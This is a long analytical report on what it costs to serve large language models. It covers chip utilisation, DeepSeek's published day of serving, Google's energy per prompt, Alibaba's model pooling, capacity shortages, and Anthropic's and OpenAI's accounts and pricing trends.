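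Groq's chips, for example, keep the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is why Erdil leaves them out of his comparison of providers that use Nvidia hardware. The chip can read this memory very quickly, so it wastes less time when the batch is small, which makes fast answers easier to provide. But each chip has only a little of this memory, so one copy of a large model needs many chips, and the operator has to pay for all of them even when only one person is using the model.

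### What idle hardware costs a small operator

Anyone can download Llama, but they may not be able to run it as cheaply as a large company can. Patil surveyed more than 15 online calculators for AI costs, and over 90 per cent took only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. A company that relies on one of these calculators could easily assume it will pay the lower price per token of a heavily used chip.

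An organisation whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day, each the same length as in Patil's tests, would pay about $168 a day to run one H100, or $65 per million output tokens at that volume. At the June list prices, including input, the same questions would cost about $54 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $102 with GPT-5.5, both of which are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Running a stronger open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3, on the eight-chip server described earlier would cost $576 a day.

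The H100 could answer more than a million of these questions a day, so it would be idle almost all the time. If the staff could wait until evening, the organisation could rent the chip briefly and run all 10,000 questions together. Not counting the time needed to load the model, this would take about eight minutes and cost less than a dollar at the speed Patil measured with 25 requests a second.

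Staff who need answers immediately can't do this. Their organisation must either keep paying for an idle chip, perhaps because its data must stay on its own machines, or share hardware with others, usually by sending its questions to a company that serves the same model to many customers.

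## Production records: what serving a large public takes

An operator with real customers can't choose its load the way a benchmark tester can. Most people send their requests during the day, prompts vary greatly in length, and some chips must be kept free for sudden surges. Few companies publish how much hardware this takes, but DeepSeek gave an unusually complete account of one day of its service in early 2025.

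### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model and R1, a reasoning model of the same design, took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Chinese time. More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, was already in a KV cache on disk. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, and users received text at 20 to 22 tokens a second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company overview that contains these figures.

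At that speed, writing 168 billion tokens in a day takes about 93,000 simultaneous streams. Only about 30 copies of the models served them. DeepSeek runs prefill (reading prompts) and decode (writing answers) on separate hardware, with four servers for each prefill copy and 18 for each decode copy. The speeds it reports per server imply that about 95 servers handled prefill and 131 handled decode, enough for 24 prefill copies and seven decode copies. Each decode copy therefore had nearly 13,000 streams in progress, or 88 per chip.

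Batches of this size suit the models, which use only eight of each layer's 256 experts per token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes, as Pope does, that such a sparse design needs far more users than a dense one to be cheap to run.

DeepSeek accepted a low speed in return. A 500-token answer took about 24 seconds to write, though it could take as little as seven under the network limit calculated by Zhao and colleagues. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, writing cost about $0.30 per million tokens, not counting the prompts. In Erdil's model, a service more than five times as fast costs $1.10 per million tokens.

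The day cost $87,072 at the assumed rent. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, a profit of 545 per cent on cost. Its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek doesn't say how much it earned, but it needed only about 15 per cent of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent, which doesn't include salaries, research or training. Baptista notes in *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* that the company had never before revealed anything about its profit margins on inference.

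The cost also doesn't include idle servers. The service used as many as 278 servers at the busiest time of day, and at night DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. A company with no other work for its chips would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, which would have raised the cost by 23 per cent.

Other services may have more capacity to spare. *ROSE* (2026) replayed 24 hours of real requests to a small model on eight H800s and found that the chips' processing units were only 18.9 per cent utilised on average. That figure depends on how many chips the researchers provided, so it doesn't show how busy the original service was. The paper proposes keeping a second model on the serving chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning whenever there is spare capacity. Sharing chips this way is harder than moving whole servers at night, and the existing sharing methods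 the researchers tested made users wait too long and slowed training.

A partial check by an outside team makes DeepSeek's reported speed of 14,800 tokens a second per server believable. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, in a test on 96 H100 chips with public software and 2,000-token prompts, each server generated 22,300 tokens a second. DeepSeek's figure is lower, but its texts were longer and its chips had slower connections.

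The test can't confirm how many people used the service or how well it worked for them. DeepSeek chose which day and which figures to publish. The figures don't include how long users waited for the first token or how many requests failed, so a service that turned away half of its users could have published the same numbers.

### Training hours and serving hours

DeepSeek served the public with nearly as many chips as it had used to train V3. At 43,536 GPU-hours a day, the service would take 64 days to use the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for training V3. That total leaves out the further training R1 needed, so matching the training of both models would take longer.

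| | Training V3 | Serving V3 and R1 for 64 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,814 on average |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 2.79 million |
| Tokens processed | 14.8 trillion | 17.0 trillion read, 10.8 trillion written |
| Arithmetic (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

(The serving figures assume that every day was like the one DeepSeek described. They leave out cached input, and the arithmetic follows the 2*N* rule.)

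Over those 64 days, the service would provide about 16,000 years of streams. The operation count gave about 70,000 years for the same computing, more than four times as much. Most of the gap arises because the operation count excluded reading prompts. In practice, the model read 1.6 new tokens for every token it wrote, and this reading took about 42 per cent of the servers.

The chips also did less arithmetic per second than in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek averaged 4,026 new input tokens a second on each chip that reads and 1,850 output tokens a second on each chip that writes. By the 2*N* rule, the reading chips did about 300 trillion operations a second, close to the 340 trillion of the main training run. The writing chips did about 140 trillion, even with 88 streams each, because they spent so much time fetching weights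 and caches from memory.

On that day, the average stream had 4,989 tokens in its cache, and 88 such caches take up 31 of a chip's 80 gigabytes. This was a chat service, and the same hardware would support far fewer agents with long texts.

### How much larger services have become

DeepSeek's 776 billion input and output tokens a day come to about 540 million a minute. OpenAI's API reached 15 billion a minute in late March 2026, nearly 28 times as many, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The article gives a figure of 6 billion for October 2025, so by its count the load grew to two and a half times its October level in about half a year. Geekflare's account of that October's conference gives 8 billion instead.

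The largest published count is for the whole of China, where the National Data Administration reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024 (cited in Aun, Liew and colleagues, *Token-as-a-Utility*, 2026).

If these services processed as many tokens per chip as DeepSeek did, OpenAI's API would need about 50,000 H800s and China about 330,000. Both figures are very rough, because larger models need more chip time per token, newer chips are faster, and neither source gives the number of cached input tokens, which take little computation to process. A published token count shows how popular a service is, but without the number of chips it is very little help in estimating what the service costs.

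### Energy per prompt at Google

Google reports in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of energy in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds.

The team measured power at the machines' power supplies. It included every model behind the apps, even the small ones that classify or route prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, and the processors and memory of their host computers used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for a rush or a failure added 0.02, and cooling and other data-centre overheads added another 0.02. The figure leaves out training, data storage, external networks and users' own devices.

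The estimate was much lower, at 0.10 watt-hours, when the team counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what this included, so the figures don't show which service is more efficient.

Google's median is also unusual because it is based on averages for each model. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. It chose a median because a small share of prompts, either very long or sent to little-used models, used a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but it could understate total energy use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would need 10 megawatts, but the true figure must be higher if a few prompts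 use far more. Google doesn't publish the average across all prompts or the number of prompts, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

Google says that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. It attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. The 23-fold reduction includes the effect of using smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, that are trained with the help of larger ones. If Google moves most users to a smaller model, the median can fall sharply even though no single model uses less energy than before. The 33-fold figure is good evidence that Google's typical answer came to need much less energy, but it doesn't measure the reduction for an answer of the same quality.

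Even an operator with complete records can't give one exact cost for a single prompt, as Aun and colleagues prove. Requests in a batch share each reading of the model's weights, so a request costs less in a full batch than alone, and no fixed charge can match both costs. In tests with small GPUs, Aun and colleagues found that assuming a fixed batch size could make energy estimates wrong by up to 70.5 per cent. Correcting for the actual batch size reduced the largest error to 9 per cent.

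### Chips that wait for rarely used models

DeepSeek had two popular models to serve, but a cloud company may offer hundreds, most of them with few users. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem at Alibaba Cloud, which offers models to customers through its Model Studio. Of 779 models, the least used 94 per cent received only 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs, because each model needed its own GPUs with its weights loaded. A GPU assigned to one of the popular models handled about 16 times as many requests as a GPU assigned to one of the little-used models.

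Unloading a model whenever it has no work helps less than one might expect. The rarely used models in the study received one request every 27 seconds on average, and each request took about 17 seconds to answer. The chance that a model is busy at a given moment is

1 − e^(−*λT*)

where *λ* is the number of requests per second and *T* is the time each one takes. With these figures it is about 46 per cent. An operator with 100 such models would therefore need room for nearly half of them at once, although together they received fewer than four requests a second.

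The team's system, Aegaeon, can switch models partway through an answer. It stops one model after a few tokens, moves the KV caches to the host computer's memory, loads another model's weights and generates part of that model's answers before switching back. Users needn't notice the pauses, because the chip can generate tokens faster than people read them and the system can hold a few in reserve. Without special preparation, a switch could take tens of seconds. The team cut this to under a second, mostly by reusing software that was already running and loading the next model's weights in advance. In tests, one chip could serve up to seven models.

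Alibaba tried the system on 47 real models for more than three months. The number of GPUs fell by 82 per cent, from 1,192 to 213, and the team saw no missed time limits in the 70 hours of results it published. The saving applies only to models with little traffic. If Alibaba achieved it for all such models in the study, it would free about 15 per cent of the 30,000 GPUs.

The number of chips is a better measure of the saving than the published utilisation figures, which are harder to interpret. Xiang and colleagues report that utilisation rose from between 13.3 and 33.9 per cent to 48.1 per cent, but 1,192 chips at 13.3 per cent would do more work than 213 at 48.1 per cent. The earlier figures come from single installations, and a chip can count as busy while doing little useful work.

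Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since confirmed that it uses Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio, though this is the company's own account of its system. Other companies face the same problem. *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, presents a more recent system for sharing chips between models, and its co-authors include researchers from ByteDance and Novita AI.

Pooling makes it cheaper for a cloud company to keep unpopular models available. The company has less reason to withdraw a model that takes up a seventh of a chip than one that needs several dedicated chips, which matters to customers who depend on old or specialised models.

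### When requests exceed capacity

Even popular models have bursts of traffic that their chips can't handle. Alibaba recorded such bursts for a large model running on more than 2,000 GPUs. A queue works well if the burst is short. When requests arrive 10 per cent faster than the chips can answer them for one minute, the last person waits an extra six seconds. If the same overload lasts ten hours, the extra wait grows to an hour, and the operator has to reduce demand or find more chips.

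Operators can shift some demand to quieter hours, as DeepSeek did with its night-time discount in February 2025. In late March 2026, Anthropic changed its limits on each customer's Claude use per session and temporarily doubled the allowance outside busy hours. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists other limits from the same months. The coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March. GitHub announced new limits for its coding assistant, Copilot, on 10 April, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model.

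An operator could also send requests to a smaller model without telling anyone. Aun and colleagues cite research that found customers have difficulty detecting this. There is no evidence in these cases that a company did so, but token counts and energy figures would not reveal it.

Anthropic's API was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime. Customers expect 99.99 per cent availability from established cloud companies, which would allow 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The head of one software company said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

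OpenAI was short of chips too. It closed its video app, Sora, on 26 April, partly to free computing capacity for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up other projects for lack of compute. OpenAI still had Sora's weights and the chips to run them, so it could have kept the app open, but it decided the chips were better used for other customers.

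Large customers had the same trouble as individuals. Towards the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, Hindustan Times reports. In March 2026, Google warned Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*, which cites a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. Meta used Gemini for customer service, coding and detecting scams, reportedly because it performed better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta had to ask employees to use fewer tokens, and Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*, adds that the cap delayed some projects. Google itself had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use xAI's data centres.

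DeepSeek set new limits on its users in November 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday 15 November. Two days later, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* described daily quotas that some people used up in under two hours, and a limit of about 40,000 characters per input. Users could no longer continue long conversations after seven days of inactivity, and some found theirs blocked after three days.

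These rules fit what is known about serving costs, since long inputs and old conversations are expensive to process or to keep in a cache. But quotas for free users save money even when there are plenty of chips, and DeepSeek hasn't published figures for another day like those from February 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had too many users for its chips or was using more of those chips to train its next model.

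## Company accounts: what developers spend on serving and on training

A developer's accounts show roughly how it divides its money between serving current customers and training its next model, which token counts and chip numbers don't show. Few leading developers publish their accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is more reliable than a press announcement because investors can sue over false statements in it. But Anthropic chose how to sort its costs into categories, and that choice affects every comparison below.

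### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first six months of 2025 and 2026, combining figures from the filing with its own estimates:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
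| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Press estimate |
| Serving's share of compute | at most 44% | at most 27% | Calculated from the filing |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% | Calculated from the filing |

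Serving's share is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. The share fell even though Anthropic's spending on serving more than doubled, because its spending on all other compute grew fivefold.

Anthropic's gross margin rose because revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving grew only 2.3-fold. The company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill in any one quarter hardly depends on how many customers it has. For every dollar it spent on compute, it earned $0.40 in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

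Fuller use of chips probably explains part of this, as Patil's benchmarks would suggest. More efficient models also helped. Scarcity may have supported Anthropic's prices too, because the company had more demand than it could serve. The accounts don't separate these effects. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent without reducing Anthropic's margins.

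### What caused the third-quarter loss

A week later, Anthropic replaced the first version with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose unaudited accounts ran to the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, but made an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

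Anthropic gave two main reasons. It spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and it recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without this non-cash charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Total compute spending reached $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so each dollar spent on compute brought in about $1.72 in revenue, less than in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

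The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but serving and training caused very little of it. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the charge for these notes and similar instruments at $94.3 billion over nine months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives $72.4 billion for the first six months. That leaves about $21.9 billion for the third quarter, or 94 per cent of the net loss.

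By contrast, Anthropic still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, having raised $141.1 billion since its founding. The blogger Zvi considers the company profitable for most purposes, citing its operating profit in the second quarter and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. That seems fair for the first half, but many of its largest compute contracts had not yet begun to cost much.

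### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and frequent critic of AI companies, made its audited 2025 statement public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors therefore treats the figures as reported rather than filed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which left a gross margin of about 43 per cent. It spent another $19.18 billion on research and development. Total costs came to $34 billion and the operating loss to $20.92 billion. As at Anthropic, items outside the company's normal operations made the net loss much larger, at $60.4 billion.

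OpenAI paid about 81 per cent of its cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion total, so around $10 billion must have come under other headings. If nearly all the money paid for compute, serving took a little under 40 per cent of the Microsoft bill and research most of the rest. That would put OpenAI's share for 2025 between Anthropic's shares for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but the assumption may be wrong, since OpenAI could also have paid Microsoft for other things.

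### Why the two margins are hard to compare

Anthropic's margin rose from 12 to 85 per cent within a year, so comparing its 2026 margin with OpenAI's for 2025 is a poor way to judge which company serves its users more efficiently. The companies also have different kinds of users, and may count different expenses as costs of serving them.

Anthropic's cost of revenue excludes the cost of serving free users. Adding Tom's Hardware's upper estimate of that cost lowers the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85 to 81 per cent. The effect could be much larger at OpenAI, where more than nine in ten weekly users don't pay. A developer can count the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue or as advertising. Counting it as advertising raises the reported gross margin, although total spending stays the same.

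Partner fees have a similar effect. Anthropic sells some of its models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the partner's share under sales and marketing. If a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20 and the answers cost $15 to produce, Anthropic would report a gross margin of 85 per cent. A developer that counted only the $80 it received would report 81 per cent, though both would have $65 left. When Tom's Hardware subtracts partner fees and marketing as well as serving costs, Anthropic's margin falls to 66 per cent.

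Hardware costs are harder to divide between serving and training, because the same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it splits their cost. The cost of chips it keeps free for sudden surges in demand could reasonably count as serving, or as research if researchers use them in the meantime. Reclassifying $1 billion of the first half's compute costs from research to serving would lower the gross margin from 85 to 79 per cent.

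Research spending also includes a lot of inference, because Anthropic's employees use Claude for their own work and reinforcement learning requires generating a lot of text. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the compute budget, but inference for all purposes may have taken much more.

### Does serving lose money on every answer?

Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill by $7.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and by $7.1 billion in the third quarter despite the expensive short-term contracts. These figures rule out, as a general description of Anthropic in 2026, the common criticism that AI companies lose money on every answer and so lose more as they gain customers. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the company divides its shared hardware, because the surplus remains even if all its compute is counted as answering paying customers.

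The claim was closer to the truth in early 2025, when Anthropic's revenue barely covered its cost of revenue plus the cost of free access. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was well above its reported serving costs but below its total payments to Microsoft, so whether the claim holds for OpenAI depends on how the company divided its costs.

An average surplus still leaves room for unprofitable customers. Someone who pays for each token brings in more money by using the model more. A subscriber pays the same fee for one question or a thousand. If tokens sold individually have a gross margin of *m*, a subscription breaks even when the subscriber's usage, valued at the ordinary price per token, reaches

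monthly fee ÷ (1 − *m*)

A hypothetical $20 subscription would break even at $133 of usage a month if the margin were 85 per cent, and at $35 if it were 43 per cent. These figures are rough because a company's overall margin combines subscribers with customers who pay per token, and individual models can have very different margins.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was priced at $15 per million output tokens in June 2026. At that price, a subscriber who gets thirty 500-token answers a day uses about $7 worth of output a month, which costs Anthropic about $1 at the 85 per cent margin. An agent that writes 67 tokens a second for eight hours a day produces $29 worth of output daily and passes the $133 mark on the fifth day. Both examples leave out input tokens, which add a great deal to the cost of an agent that keeps rereading a long text.

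Most subscribers could therefore be very profitable while a few heavy users cost far more than they pay. This gives a developer a strong reason to limit usage, as Anthropic did with its caps per session, even when it has enough chips. It also means that genuine screenshots of one customer's enormous usage are very weak evidence about the company's average margin.

### Do developers spend equally on serving and training?

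Erdil's theory predicts that serving and training take similar amounts of compute. Anthropic came close to this in the first half of 2025, when it spent $1.02 billion on serving paying customers, up to $0.12 billion on serving free users, and at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use. A year later, it spent two to two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving, depending on whether serving includes free users.

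Training and inference therefore do not get exactly equal shares of compute, but Erdil's formula allows for this. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, which the formula can justify if extra training saves enough inference compute. That share is also well below the 90 per cent training share assumed for 2024 in the *GATE* model.

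Timing complicates the comparison. Erdil compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running that model over its lifetime. The accounts show spending over a single six-month period on running existing models and on developing later ones. A company that expects many more customers next year has good reason to spend more on training now.

If Anthropic's serving costs grow 2.3-fold again, they will reach about $5.6 billion in the first half of 2027, nearly what the company spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. But the $1.20 billion it spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 was only half of its serving costs a year later. The accounts support the idea that neither kind of spending greatly outweighs the other, but they are too coarse to show whether Anthropic chose the best split.

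### How profitable models can belong to a company that loses money

A model earns money after its training ends, but by then the developer is already paying to train the next one. If each new model costs several times as much as the last, the company can lose more money every year even though every model earns back its cost. In this simplified example, a model takes a year to train and earns money only in the following year. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

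| Year | Revenue | Serving | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 16 | +16 |

The first model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion after serving costs. The second and third models also bring in twice what they cost to train. The company loses money for three years only because it keeps quadrupling its training budget, and it makes a large profit as soon as it stops.

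The profit depends on the third model's success. If revenue and serving costs in year 4 stay at the year 3 level, a model that cost $16 billion to train brings in only $8 billion after serving costs. The success of the first two models doesn't protect the company, because most of its money is in the third.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this description of the business, though they don't list profits by model. Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving costs in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly $1.2 billion it had spent on training, research and internal compute a year earlier. It paid for salaries, sales and further research out of the $13.9 billion, including work on models it may not have released yet. OpenAI had $5.6 billion left after serving costs in 2025 and spent more than three times as much on research and development. It will need much more revenue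 from later models to earn that back.

A developer also can't simply stop training and collect the profit, as the company in the table could, because its competitors would soon have better models and its customers could switch. Some research spending is therefore a recurring cost of keeping its revenue, and gross margin alone makes the business look better than it is.

### Compute bought years ahead

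By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its minimum purchase commitments, which don't include equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the stated total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

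Reporters arrived at the press estimates of around $800 billion, published a week earlier, by adding up the contracts described in the first version of the prospectus, which left the total blank. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites the New York Times' tally of up to $807 billion and warns that some of those agreements were conditional.

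*Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report in The Standard, puts the amount due at about $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion in total before the end of 2030. The first year's amount is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. The remaining $378 billion averages about $116 billion a year. Compute took 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share while paying $116 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, roughly three times its third-quarter pace.

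Anthropic has grown much faster than that in the past, but its revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The company could have trouble meeting its commitments if demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, and its other products is nearing saturation (Understanding AI, 2026). Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for the chips.

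Much of Anthropic's spending is hard to avoid. Reuters reported in September that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Some contracts are more flexible. One with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, will allow either side to end it at 90 days' notice from early 2027. That reduces Anthropic's financial risk, but it also means the company can't count on having the chips.

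Buying too little capacity is expensive too, as the third quarter showed. The choice is easiest to see for one extra chip. If Anthropic reserves it years ahead, it pays the lower price whether or not customers need it. If it waits, it pays the higher short-term price, but only if they do. Reserving is cheaper when

probability that the chip is needed > long-term price ÷ short-term price

If short-term capacity costs twice as much as reserved capacity, the company should reserve any chip that it is more likely than not to need. A chip that customers don't need can still train a model, which favours reserving even more. But this reasoning holds only if the company can survive being wrong about hundreds of thousands of chips at once, because a fall in demand would leave many of them without paying work.

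Anthropic now has more money to cover the cost of such a mistake. On 18 November 2026, it priced its shares at $83 each. The company itself offered about 956 million of them, worth $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), which would cover a little more than the first year of commitments.

The amended filing also warns that Anthropic's partners may be unable to borrow enough to buy the chips they have promised, which would leave it short of capacity no matter how much its customers were willing to pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic's commitments to them are among its largest, at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. If its revenue fell short, Anthropic would have to renegotiate with companies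 that sell rival models.

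## Market data: prices, rival hosts and open-weight models

Few developers publish accounts, but nearly all publish prices, and archived web pages show what they charged a year or two ago. A price includes the seller's margin as well as its costs, so it can fall because serving has become cheaper or because competition has cut the seller's profit. Cheap serving could also affect who supplies AI, either by letting many companies into the market or by helping a few large ones undercut the rest.

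### The price of matching an older model

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. By May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.13 and did better on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI found the cheapest model at each date that reached a given score, then fitted an exponential trend to those models' prices. By this trend, the lowest price for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

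Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. It dropped 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, over seven months of 2024, and would have fallen about 900-fold if the same pace had lasted a year. That trend is based on four prices, the fewest Epoch AI accepts.

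Prices also fell in jumps. The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance dropped from $6 to $0.50 within about a week in early 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku. It fell to $0.13 in May, but only to $0.12 by December. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Its data end in early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, whose price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer.

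### Better models at the old price

Newer data show a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Statistical agencies often follow the price of the same product from month to month. By that method, AI became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But developers seldom cut the price of a model that is already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and the method misses the improvement. Zhu therefore estimates how price depends on capability:

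log price = constant + *b* × capability + month effect

The month effect measures how the price of the same capability changes over time. Its change equals the change in the average log price minus *b* times the change in average capability. The average log of posted prices rose by 0.07 a year, while *b* times the gain in average capability was 0.58 a year. The log price of the same capability therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price fall of about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent.

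Epoch AI's median estimate is a 50-fold fall in price per year, or 98 per cent. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks the general level of prices. But even when Zhu tracks only the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price falls by just 37 per cent a year. Prices probably fell more slowly after January 2025 than in the two years before, although only 14 models were above that threshold at the start.

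The result depends heavily on the months chosen. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data then. Starting in February instead of January lowers the yearly fall to 35 per cent. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall.

The first version of the paper included August 2026, which raises the yearly fall to 52 per cent. But Zhu took the August prices from live websites and all the earlier ones from archives. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source. Zhu warns against forecasting from a rate measured over such a short period.

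### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

Customers pay for tokens, but what they want is finished work. If they can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost of a finished task is

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In this hypothetical example, a newer model charges a fifth as much per token but reasons at length before it answers:

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
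|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | −80% |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 15,000 | +650% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.020 | $0.030 | +50% |
| Attempts that succeed | 40% | 90% | |
| Cost per success | $0.050 | $0.033 | −33% |

The customer saves money here because the older model failed so often. On an easy task that both models always complete, the newer one costs 50 per cent more.

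Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks from the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. The fall was much smaller when they included all models. The fall also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 31-fold a year for the highest scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had only 21 prices, which are consistent with no fall.

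Meanwhile, the average cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and wrote longer reasoning, and a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars with some of them.

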